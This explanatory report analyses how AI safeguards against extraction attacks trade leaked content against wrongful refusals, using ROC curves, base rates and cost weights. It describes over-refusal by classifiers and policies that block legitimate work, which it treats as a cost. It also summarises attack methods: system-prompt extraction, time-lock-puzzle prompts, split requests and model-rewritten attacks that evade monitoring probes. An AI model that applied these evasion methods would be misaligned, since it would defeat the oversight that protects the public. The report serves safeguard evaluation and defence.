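# The cost of refusals when AI safeguards are tuned against extraction attacks

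## Extraction attacks, safeguards and the two ways they err

An extraction attack is an attempt to obtain something from an AI system that its developer means to withhold: dangerous knowledge, a hidden prompt, text from the training data, or the model's own capabilities. Developers try to stop these attacks with safeguards, including training the model to refuse, programs that screen its traffic, and rules about who may use it. Anything an attacker still obtains is called leakage. Safeguards also block people with legitimate requests, and tightening them to reduce leakage usually blocks more of these people.

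*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone asking a chatbot which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An immunologist might need the answer for a vaccine. An attacker might need it to help a virus escape the immune system, and might ask it as one of a series of ordinary-looking questions that together replace one the system would refuse. A filter that reads only the text gives the same result in both cases. If it passes the question, the attacker gets the answer, and if it blocks the question, the immunologist goes without. More training data would not help, because the input does not include who is asking or why. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) makes the same argument about computer security, where an intruder and the person cleaning up after the intrusion can submit the same piece of malicious code. The two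 groups may well send different requests most of the time, but when they send the same one, the code alone is not enough to tell them apart, and a stated purpose helps little because an attacker can lie.

A filter can also fail on requests that differ in wording. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models no efficient filter can tell adversarial prompts from innocent ones. Their proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model it guards. This is a fair assumption, since a filter as powerful as the model would take as much computing to run and would itself need guarding. The proof hides a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but takes a long, fixed amount of computing to open. The model has time to open the puzzle but the filter doesn't, so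 the filter can't distinguish the prompt from any other. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof is contrived, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't give an error rate for any filter now in use. An earlier paper, *LLM Censorship* (2023), shows that an attacker can also succeed without cryptography, by assembling a forbidden answer from several permitted ones. A filter that judges each answer separately would miss this.

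### What attackers try to extract

Dangerous knowledge is information that would help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several cases involving the company's Claude models. In May 2026 a safeguard blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways relevant to how it spreads and evades immunity, and they planned to do the work at a military research institute. No safeguard stopped a customer of an unauthorised reseller who had Claude draft a complete application, in about an hour, on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the body's defences. If such help reaches someone who means harm, the victims are members of the public who may never have used the system. But this kind of research also contributes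 to vaccines and treatments, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Even with account records and weeks of messages to examine, the company could not tell whether some of these requests were attacks or honest work.

Hidden prompts are the instructions a company places before every user's message to make a general model behave as its product. After a Twitter user claimed to have recovered the hidden prompt of Bing Chat, Microsoft's early chatbot, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested how easily this could be done. Testing on prompts they already knew, they recovered at least nine tenths of the text in most cases, on all eleven models they tried. Extraction hurts the company that wrote the prompt, because many products run on a model that anyone can rent, and a competitor who has the prompt can more or less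 reproduce the product. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, point out that prompts may also contain private configuration details and user permissions, so a leak can expose the organisation to further attacks. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes its own system prompts and does not try to stop people from eliciting them.

Models also memorise some of the text they learn from. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to reproduce exact passages of its training data. Later work found that personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers were particularly vulnerable. This harms people whose details were on pages the developer collected. An average memorisation rate can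 understate the risk to them, because models disproportionately memorise rare and oddly formatted text.

The last target is the model's ability. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Distillation becomes an extraction attack when someone does it covertly to another company's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had attributed a larger campaign to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims, but the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) give a similar account of six Chinese companies in a joint advisory.

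Distillation harms other people as well as the developer that paid for the original research. The attackers often use stolen customer credentials, and some of the laboratories fed their own users' conversations, including names and company data, into Claude to harvest its replies. Anthropic also argues that a copied model loses the original's safeguards, in which case the public would bear part of the harm.

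Requests used for distillation can look like ordinary ones. Anthropic gives a typical example in which the user tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. A real analyst could send the same prompt word for word. It becomes suspicious only when variants arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, so a safeguard has to monitor traffic as a whole to detect the attack.

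### The main safeguards

Refusal training builds the safeguard into the model. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the current practice, in which a developer writes a detailed policy, has people and other models produce examples from it, and trains the model to refuse the requests that the policy forbids. The model then decides from the wording of the conversation, which can mislead it. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests that differed only in their opening lines. Both asked for the same actions on a company's cloud storage, including collecting files that looked like passwords. All three models refused one request and carried out the other. If requests should be judged by the actions they ask for, at least one of those decisions must be wrong.

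A company that builds on someone else's model usually cannot retrain it, but it can add instructions to the system prompt, such as never to reveal the prompt itself. Das and colleagues tested this instruction on five models and three collections of prompts. It stopped all the attacks they tried on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. On Gemma-2, a smaller model from Google, the attacks still succeeded 65% to 75% of the time, and on Falcon-3 the success rate ranged from about 1% on one collection to 79% on another. All five models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the spread, which shows that the same instruction can be a good safeguard on one model and nearly useless on another. The five metrics that Das and colleagues define all measure how much of the prompt escapes, and none measures whether the added instruction makes a model decline ordinary questions.

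Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that screen traffic. An input classifier reads the request before the model answers. An output classifier also reads the answer, which gives it more information. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's staff write rules that separate forbidden content from allowed content, generate training examples from the rules, and train the classifier on those examples. When the classifier fires, the system can refuse, or it can use a fallback, passing the request to a less capable model. Screening is easier when the developer knows exactly what text it wants to protect. To guard a hidden prompt, a program can compare each answer with the prompt and withhold any answer that repeats too much of it. Dangerous knowledge has no single text to compare with, so the classifier has to judge meaning. Anthropic released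 Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn customers that the company tuned the model's classifiers first for robustness and that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, instead of the words. To make one, a developer records the activations on requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, trains the probe to tell the two groups apart, and then runs it on live traffic. This adds little computation because the model produces the activations anyway. The theorem of Ball and colleagues concerns filters outside the model, so it does not apply directly to probes, which can use the results of more computation than a small outside filter can perform. Probes might therefore succeed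 where such filters fail, but this does not show that they do. The same text in the same conversation also produces the same activations whoever sends it, so a probe cannot distinguish the immunologist from an attacker who sends the same request.

Developers usually combine several of these safeguards. The model may still refuse a request that the classifier misses, and an honest user's request has to pass every layer too.

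### Four outcomes and two errors

However it works inside, a safeguard that either flags a request or passes it has four possible outcomes.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | Attack stopped (true positive) | Attack missed (false negative) |
| Legitimate request | Wrongful refusal (false positive) | Normal service (true negative) |

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of real attacks that the safeguard flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests it flags. Each describes one row of the table. A developer needs both, because a system that blocked everything would have a perfect detection rate. Most classifiers produce a score and act when it passes a threshold, so moving the threshold changes both rates together. A ROC curve plots this relation.

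A third quantity, the base rate, is the share of all requests that are real attacks. Together with the two error rates, it determines what share of flags are false. Suppose that a service handles a million requests and that 100 of them are attacks. A safeguard with a detection rate of 95% stops 95 of the attacks. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 legitimate requests, so more than 99% of its flags are false. The figures are invented, but the imbalance is typical of any service where attacks are rare. Most work can be legitimate even among users whom a developer has reason to suspect. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

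Over-refusal means refusing, blocking or downgrading a request that the developer's own policy would allow. Downgrading includes fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead of the one the user asked for. A refusal that follows from the policy is not over-refusal, even if it annoys or harms the user.

### Mistaken flags and deliberate policy

Refused users can seldom tell whether the refusal was a mistake. According to Bricken and colleagues, the software interface for Fable 5 returns the same status, "refusal", whether a classifier blocked the request or the model itself declined. A classifier block may carry a label such as "bio" or "cyber", but this only identifies the subject, not whether the block was an error.

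Yet many blocks are intentional. Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four categories. It prohibits some outright, such as writing ransomware, because they help attackers far more than defenders. It intends to allow routine work such as debugging and log analysis, so a block there is a false positive. The two categories in between cover dual-use work, which can serve attack or defence. The riskier of these includes penetration testing, in which a client pays a specialist to try to break into the client's own systems. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do such work routinely, but blocks it until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. A tester whom Fable 5 refuses therefore loses legitimate work even though the classifier is working as intended.

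The safety margin is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign, because classifiers that trigger more readily miss fewer harmful requests. The company would prefer to allow these likely benign requests, so blocking them is over-refusal by the definition above, even though the company accepted these refusals in advance and did not make them by mistake.

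Safeguards can also miss attacks by design. In two of Anthropic's biology cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins and venoms, largely unimpeded. Anthropic writes that this was intended, because it had built the classifier to keep known weapons of mass harm away from novices, and novel compounds that might become either medicines or poisons fell outside that purpose. If one of those projects turned out to be malicious, the knowledge would have leaked even though the classifier worked as intended.

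The legitimate work lost to refusals is therefore easy to undercount. A developer that measures errors against its own policy can lower its count of false positives by forbidding more. If it forbids all virology questions, refusing a virologist no longer counts as an error, even though the virologist still goes without an answer. Measuring the whole loss would mean counting and valuing both the legitimate work that the policy forbids and the work that the classifier blocks by mistake. Linder and colleagues address part of this problem by proposing that a refusal policy should weigh the harm a request could do against its benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make it. Their ratings come from expert judgement, though, and they do not claim objective measurement. It is unclear how much legitimate work a developer should give up to stop one more leak, or whether anyone measures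 that work well enough to decide.

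## How a threshold turns scores into refusals

A classifier gives each request a score, often between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the request looks like an attack. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system refuses requests that score above it. A request that scores 0.62 goes through if the threshold is 0.7. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.6, the request still scores 0.62, but the user gets a refusal.

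Developers can choose the threshold using legitimate requests alone. They score a large sample, decide what share they are willing to flag, and set the threshold at the score that only this share exceeds. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set several of Anthropic's classifiers this way, so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This method fixes the false positive rate, and the detection rate is whatever share of attacks scores above the threshold. A developer can also choose the threshold that minimises a weighted total of false positives and missed attacks, but it must then decide how much worse one error is than the other.

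### Moving the threshold

A ROC curve has the detection rate on its vertical axis, the false positive rate on its horizontal axis and a point for every threshold. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the system flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A safeguard that flagged requests at random would give a diagonal line between these corners, so a useful safeguard has a curve above that line. A deployed system uses one threshold, which puts it at one point on its curve, called the operating point.

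*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports results at two settings for one type of probe that screens requests to Google's Gemini model for signs of cyberattacks. At the more permissive setting, the probe caught 83% of plainly worded attacks and wrongly flagged 0.21% of ordinary requests and 2.0% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. At the stricter setting, it caught 91% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the ordinary requests and 6.7% of the cybersecurity questions. The stricter setting thus caught eight more attacks in every hundred but more than tripled the rate of wrongful flags. The two sets of results may come from separately trained copies of the probe, so the change in threshold may not explain the whole difference.

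A single threshold also produces different false positive rates for different people. At both operating points, the probe flagged harmless cybersecurity questions almost ten times as often as ordinary requests. An average over all traffic would mostly reflect the ordinary requests, because there are far more of them.

### Why the area under the curve can mislead

Researchers often summarise a ROC curve by the area under it, abbreviated AUC or AUROC. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate request. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a classifier that ranks every attack above every legitimate request. Researchers can use it to compare classifiers without choosing a threshold.

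The area under the ROC curve averages over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, but nobody would run a chatbot that refused half of its legitimate users. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that more than half of the area comes from false positive rates above 50%. They were studying attacks that guess whether a particular record was in a model's training data. There the attacker runs the classifier, but the statistics are the same. One simple attack guessed correctly 60% of the time on a balanced test, but identified none of the training records when its false positive rate was limited to 0.1%.

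AI safeguards can have the same problem. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) evaluates monitors for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. On one test set, a monitor had an area under the curve of 0.957 but caught only 64% of the cases it was meant to catch when its threshold was certified for a 5% false positive rate. On another test set, the area was lower, at 0.935, but detection was higher, at 72%. A 5% false positive rate is very lax for a public chatbot, because it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million legitimate requests.

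Detection usually falls further as the allowed false positive rate is lowered. If the scores of legitimate requests and attacks formed two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an area under the ROC curve of 0.957, the classifier would catch 78% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, 54% at 1%, 25% at 0.1% and 19% at 0.05%. Real scores rarely follow such curves, but the example shows that a classifier with a large area can still miss four out of five attacks at a low false positive rate.

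One remedy is to report the detection rate at a stated low false positive rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports it at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% for detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. It uses these rates on the grounds that legitimate prompts dominate real traffic and even a modest false positive rate may make a safeguard unusable. The lowest of them is still 20 times the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic has published for its classifiers.

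This region is also hard to see on an ordinary plot. If the horizontal axis is 20 centimetres long and runs from 0 to 100%, a false positive rate of 0.05% is a tenth of a millimetre from the left edge, and 0.38% is less than a millimetre from it. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to each tenfold change. If it runs from 0.001% to 100% over the same 20 centimetres, the two rates are about 3.5 centimetres apart, far enough for a reader to compare detection at each.

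*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) computes the area on a logarithmic axis, using only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. It averages over a range because detection at a single low rate is sensitive to noise. In a sample of 200 legitimate prompts, the threshold for a 1% rate depends on the two or three highest scores, and a 0.05% rate would need a sample of many thousands. The range goes no lower than 0.1%, so the measure leaves out the rate at which Anthropic's classifiers run.

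### Rare attacks and many false alarms

When attacks are rare, moving the threshold changes the number of false alarms far more than the number of attacks caught. We can see this by comparing two settings for a hypothetical service that receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are attacks.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 0.38% |
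| Attacks caught per day | 9 | 9.5 on average |
| Legitimate requests flagged per day | about 500 | about 3,800 |
| False alarms per attack caught | about 56 | about 400 |

Moving from setting A to setting B adds about 3,300 wrongful flags a day and catches one more attack every two days. The top two rows alone make both settings look excellent.

The number of false alarms per attack caught is the false positive rate divided by the detection rate, multiplied by the number of legitimate requests per attack. That last number is about 100,000 in this example, so even a tiny false positive rate produces many false alarms for each attack caught. If attacks were a hundred times more common, at 1,000 a day, setting A would raise about one false alarm for every two attacks caught, and setting B about four for every attack caught. The ROC curve would be the same in both cases, because neither of its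 axes depends on the base rate. A developer therefore needs to estimate how common attacks are, as well as measure the curve, to work out the burden on users.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about programs that watch computer systems for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. If the program flagged all 20 of those records and wrongly flagged about one in 100,000 of the others, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged only 70% of the intrusion records, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But if the false alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits the usefulness of such a program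 more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

At Setting A, 9 of the roughly 509 daily flags are real, which is about that 2% level. Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring the alarms long before the share of real ones fell this low. An automatic safeguard doesn't need an officer to respond to its flags, so a developer can run it at a level where Axelsson's program would be useless. Its false alarms become refusals for users.

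### Cascades and better curves

A developer who considers 3,800 wrongful flags a day too many can raise the threshold, but the system will then miss more attacks. This moves the system along its existing curve. The developer can instead build a classifier that separates attacks from legitimate requests more accurately, which gives a new curve where the system detects more attacks at the same false positive rate. A lower refusal rate alone doesn't show which change the developer made.

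Anthropic's recent classifiers show how a developer might find a better curve and afford to run it. The company calls them constitutional classifiers because their training examples are based on written rules. The 2025 version used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. This helps because an answer can look harmless on its own. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, so they put it in a cascade.

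In a cascade, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which uses more computing and makes the final decision. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to referring a case to a manager. A wrong flag from the first classifier uses extra computing but doesn't by itself cause a refusal, so the developer can set its threshold very low. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first classifier flagged the vast majority of known attacks and passed about 10% of all traffic to the second.

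The production version uses a probe as the low-compute classifier. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of requests, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal. Refusing every request the probe escalated would have produced about 110 times as many refusals.

A cascade can still miss attacks at the first stage, because the second classifier, which uses more computing, never receives what the first one passes. If the first classifier catches 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches about 94%. This is why the first classifier has to flag so freely. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of four systems suggests that the main benefit of a cascade is that it saves computing.

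| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier refused fewer requests than the older design, and the people Anthropic paid to attack it found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt. Improvement on both measures is good evidence of a better curve, though the systems guarded different models. The two-stage cascade did about as well on both measures with less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's compute, but much of that saving came from newer models and better engineering rather than from the two-stage design.

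The production system is harder to judge from the table. Attackers found fewer weaknesses in it than in the two-stage cascade, but it also refused more requests, so it could have a better curve or just a stricter threshold on the same curve. Clearer evidence comes from a separate test, in which Cunningham and colleagues set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and ran the same collection of attacks against each. At that rate, averaging the probe's score with an external classifier's score let fewer attacks through than either alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes. The production system combines its scores in a similar way, so it probably has a better curve.

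Two details make the improvement less impressive for legitimate users. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% for its 2025 system to 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. They also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, although all of them had the same refusal rate on general conversation. A classifier can therefore have a lower average refusal rate and still refuse more harmless requests from scientists.

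Kramár and colleagues built a cascade for Gemini that puts two thresholds on the probe's score. A request below the lower threshold passes, and a request above the upper threshold is flagged. Only requests between the two go to a larger language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classifies them. Unlike the probe in Anthropic's system, this probe can block a request by itself, so the upper threshold has to be high enough that very few legitimate requests reach it. Moving the thresholds apart sends more requests to the larger model and costs more.

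The best version of this cascade had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. It sent few requests to Flash (Kramár and colleagues give 8% in one place and about 3% in another). Sending more raised the error again, because the probe was sometimes right about extreme cases that the larger model got wrong. This suggests that a cascade can improve accuracy as well as save money when its parts make different mistakes. The margins of error are wide, though, and they overlap for most of the settings compared.

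### When the traffic or the model changes

A ROC curve describes how a classifier performed on a particular set of requests. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. One detector's false positive rate rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on which of four models it was monitoring. Real users write in ways that curated collections don't cover, and some of their harmless prompts score higher. Setting the thresholds on real prompts controlled false positives better, but it also showed that the detectors mostly missed some kinds of attack despite a high area under the curve.

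An update to the underlying model can have a similar effect on a probe, because the probe reads that model's activations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate, then replaced the model without changing the probe or threshold. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The area under the curve never changed by more than 0.0058. If an update raises every score by the same amount, attacks and legitimate requests keep the same ranking, but many more legitimate requests exceed the old threshold. A developer who checked only the area under the curve would miss the increase in refusals.

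This fault is fairly easy to repair. Shire and Kim rescored stored harmless prompts with the new model and set a new threshold, which restored the intended rate in all nine comparisons of their first phase. The repair needs no new attack examples.

### When attackers adapt

Attackers cause a different kind of shift, because they can see that a request was refused and change it until it scores below the threshold. This lowers the detection rate but not the false positive rate, since legitimate users' requests keep the same scores. On the plot, the operating point moves straight down. If adaptation cut detection in setting A from 90% to 55%, the service would still wrongly flag about 500 requests a day but would catch only 5.5 attacks, so false alarms per attack caught would rise from about 56 to 91.

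Kramár and colleagues measured how far detection can fall at a single threshold. Their chosen probe missed 2.41% of attacks disguised with publicly known methods, but 42.46% of attacks rewritten by another model, using instructions the researchers had tuned to get past the monitor and still obtain a harmful answer. A curve drawn from the known attacks would have overstated detection of the rewritten ones by about 40 percentage points.

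Axelsson noted the same pattern in a US military-funded evaluation of intrusion detectors. Detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks, but false alarms did not rise to match. He suspected this was because the test used the same kind of background traffic as the training data, so the detectors were never exposed to unfamiliar but innocent activity.

A detector's average detection rate on a test set can also overstate how well it stops a determined attacker. Tehabsim and colleagues found that detection varied widely between families of attack, and that changing a detector's reference examples to cover one family better could weaken it against others. An attacker who finds the family it detects least often can keep using those attacks, and the relevant detection rate is then the one for that family.

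After Anthropic published its 2025 classifier system, further testing revealed two general ways around it, scattering a request through other text and disguising the answer. Anthropic developed the exchange classifier in response. Lowering the old system's threshold might have caught some of these attacks, but it would also have refused more legitimate requests.

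## Pricing a refusal against a leak

Whether a lower threshold is worth its extra refusals depends on what a refusal costs, what a leak costs and how common attacks are. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, argued that operators should run a detector at the threshold with the lowest expected cost, which combines the costs of false alarms and missed attacks with how common attacks are. They recommended this over judging a detector by its false alarm rate or the area under its ROC curve. The same calculation works for AI safeguards.

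### The cheapest point on the curve

Let p be the base rate, c the cost of one wrongful refusal and L the cost of one leak, and write F for the false positive rate and D for the detection rate. If correct decisions cost nothing, the average cost per request is

cost = (1 − p) × F × c + p × (1 − D) × L

Here (1 − p) × F is the share of requests that are legitimate but refused, and p × (1 − D) is the share that are attacks and get through.

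Suppose the developer lowers the threshold slightly. F rises by a small amount ΔF, which adds (1 − p) × ΔF × c in refusals. D rises by ΔD, which saves p × ΔD × L in leaks. The change pays if ΔD/ΔF, the slope of the ROC curve, is greater than (1 − p)c / pL. The curve normally flattens as F grows, so the developer should keep lowering the threshold until

slope = (1 − p)c / pL

*A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) gives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. The curve is steepest at the left, where the system refuses almost nobody. The best threshold is therefore high when attacks are rare and refusals are costly, and low when leaks are costly.

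The price ratio, L/c, is the number of wrongful refusals a developer accepts to stop one more successful attack. In the earlier example, with a million requests and 10 attacks a day, setting B refuses about 3,300 more legitimate requests a day than setting A and stops an average of 0.5 more attacks. Setting B is worth choosing only if one leak does more harm than about 6,600 wrongful refusals. The formula gives the same answer. The slope between the two settings is 5 / 0.33, or about 15.15, and (1 − p)/p is about 100,000, so the break-even ratio is 100,000 / 15.15, or about 6,600.

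The developer could also switch the safeguard off or refuse everything, which gives four choices.

| Cost of one leak, in wrongful refusals | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Less than about 56 | No safeguard |
| About 56 to 6,600 | Setting A |
| About 6,600 to 2 million | Setting B |
| More than about 2 million | Refuse everything |

These ranges are wide, so a rough estimate of L is often enough. Ulvila and Gaffney found similar ranges for the base rate. They modelled a detector on one from the 1998 evaluation funded by the US military, and assumed that a missed intrusion cost 500 times as much as a false alarm. The operator did best to ignore every alarm if fewer than about one session in 15 million was an intrusion, and to treat every session as an intrusion if more than about seven in 1,000 were. The evaluation had 43 intrusions in 660,000 sessions, and at that rate the best setting was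 the detector's most sensitive one, which caught 72% of intrusions.

Whether a stricter safeguard is worthwhile depends on the base rate of violations, which is easy to leave out. *SARC* (2026), which proposes a framework for governing AI agents, gives an example that assigns a loss of 1 unit to a wrongly blocked action and 100 to a missed violation. It concludes that raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% is worthwhile if the share of violations missed falls by more than 0.04 percentage points. This is right only if violations are as common as valid actions. If one action in 100 is a violation, the share missed has to fall by about 4 percentage points. If one action in 100,000 is a violation, even catching every violation would not make up for the extra wrongly blocked actions.

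If a classifier's score is an accurate probability that a request is an attack, refusing is cheaper than answering whenever the score is above 1/(1 + L/c), where L/c is the price ratio. At a price ratio of 6,600, the developer should refuse any request with more than about a 1 in 6,600 chance of being an attack. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) applies this rule to filters that screen the documents a chatbot retrieves, some of which an attacker may have planted. The rule fails if the scores are inaccurate. When Kumar and Sahaym padded planted documents with meaningless filler to match the length of genuine ones, their own filter missed 98.6% of them at its deployed threshold.

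Kumar and Sahaym found no other defence in their survey that set its threshold according to harm, and 12 of the 21 published evaluations they examined gave no false positive rate at the deployed threshold. Developers who don't state how they weigh a refusal against a leak still choose a threshold, and readers can usually work out the weighting from how they chose it.

### Explicit weights

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false positives on borderline requests, which are legitimate but resemble forbidden ones.

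The weights of 50 on false positives and 5 on missed attacks favour users less than they appear to, because they apply to rates calculated over very different numbers of requests. With these weights, one percentage point of false positives counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. At a base rate of 10 attacks per million requests, one point of false positives is about 10,000 refusals and ten points of missed attacks is one attack, so a missed attack counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms. A false alarm would count for more than a missed attack only if more than one request in 11 were an attack. Kramár and colleagues explain the weights partly by the rarity of attacks but give no base rate alongside them, so readers can't calculate how many false alarms Google treats as equal to one missed attack.

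An appendix describes an earlier version in which missed attacks had a weight of 1. At the same base rate, this makes one missed attack count as much as about 2,000 false alarms. That version produced fewer false positives but let too many attacks through, so Kramár and colleagues raised the weight to 5. The two weights produced the permissive and strict settings of the probe described in the previous section. Moving from the permissive setting to the strict one raised the false positive rate on ordinary requests by 0.49 percentage points and the detection rate for plainly worded attacks by 8.1 points. If 1 request in 100,000 is an attack, that is about 6,000 more refusals for each extra attack caught. This figure falls between the 2,000 and 10,000 implied by the two weights, as it should if they worked as intended.

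Each extra attack caught required fewer refusals when another model had rewritten the attacks to get past the monitor. The strict setting cut the share of these attacks missed from 69.6% to 42.5%, with about 1,800 refusals for each extra attack caught. A developer who expects skilled attackers may therefore have a better case for the strict setting than the results on plain attacks suggest, although it would still miss many attacks.

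Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on validation data that contained no borderline requests, so refusals of harmless cybersecurity questions did not affect the choice. They applied the weight of 2 on borderline requests only when scoring the finished classifiers. If they had also used it to set thresholds, its effect would have depended on how common borderline requests were in the traffic. If these made up 1% of legitimate traffic, refusing one would count about four times as much as refusing an ordinary request, because the weight would be divided among so few requests.

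For an automated search for better probe designs, Kramár and colleagues used a third set of weights: 200 for ordinary false positives, 6.7 for borderline ones and 4 for missed attacks. This time they minimised the largest weighted error instead of the average. These weights don't set a fixed trade-off between false positives and missed attacks, because reducing any error other than the largest doesn't improve the score. Borderline false positives also had more weight than missed attacks in the search, but less in the final metric.

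These changes suggest that the researchers first decided which error rates they could tolerate and then adjusted the weights to produce them. Cárdenas and colleagues describe operators doing the same thing. If a team has more false alarms than it can handle, it can raise the weight it assigns to a false alarm until the number is manageable. If that is not enough, switching the detector off eventually becomes the best option in the calculation, which means the team needs more staff or a better detector.

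### Caps on false positives

A developer can cap the false positive rate instead of stating how much worse a leak is than a refusal. Anthropic did this for several of its newer classifiers, as described earlier, and for its first constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an early prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic because its developers had prioritized robustness. For the improved version, they tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits. The false positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. On single WildChat requests, the rate itself could be at most 5%.

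*Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review, treats weights (cost-sensitive learning) and caps (the Neyman–Pearson paradigm) as separate approaches, but they are closely related. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) solves problems with caps by turning them into problems with weights. A cap fixes a point on the ROC curve, and the curve's slope at that point, together with the base rate, gives the ratio of the weights.

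We can calculate this trade-off for the earlier example classifier, whose scores form two bell curves and whose area under the ROC curve is 0.957. The last two columns give the number of refusals for each extra attack caught as the threshold reaches the cap.

| Cap on false positives | Attacks caught | Implied price, 1 attack in 100,000 requests | Implied price, 1 attack in 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
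| 5% | 78% | about 35,000 | about 350 |
| 1% | 54% | about 6,700 | about 67 |
| 0.1% | 25% | about 1,050 | about 10 |
| 0.05% | 19% | about 650 | about 6 |

When one request in 100,000 is an attack, a developer who caps false positives at 5% acts as if one leak were as bad as 35,000 refusals. If attacks rise to one request in 1,000 and the cap stays the same, the developer acts as if a leak were as bad as 350 refusals, even though each leak does as much harm as before. A cap implies a tradeoff between leaks and refusals without stating it, and that tradeoff changes whenever the base rate of attacks does.

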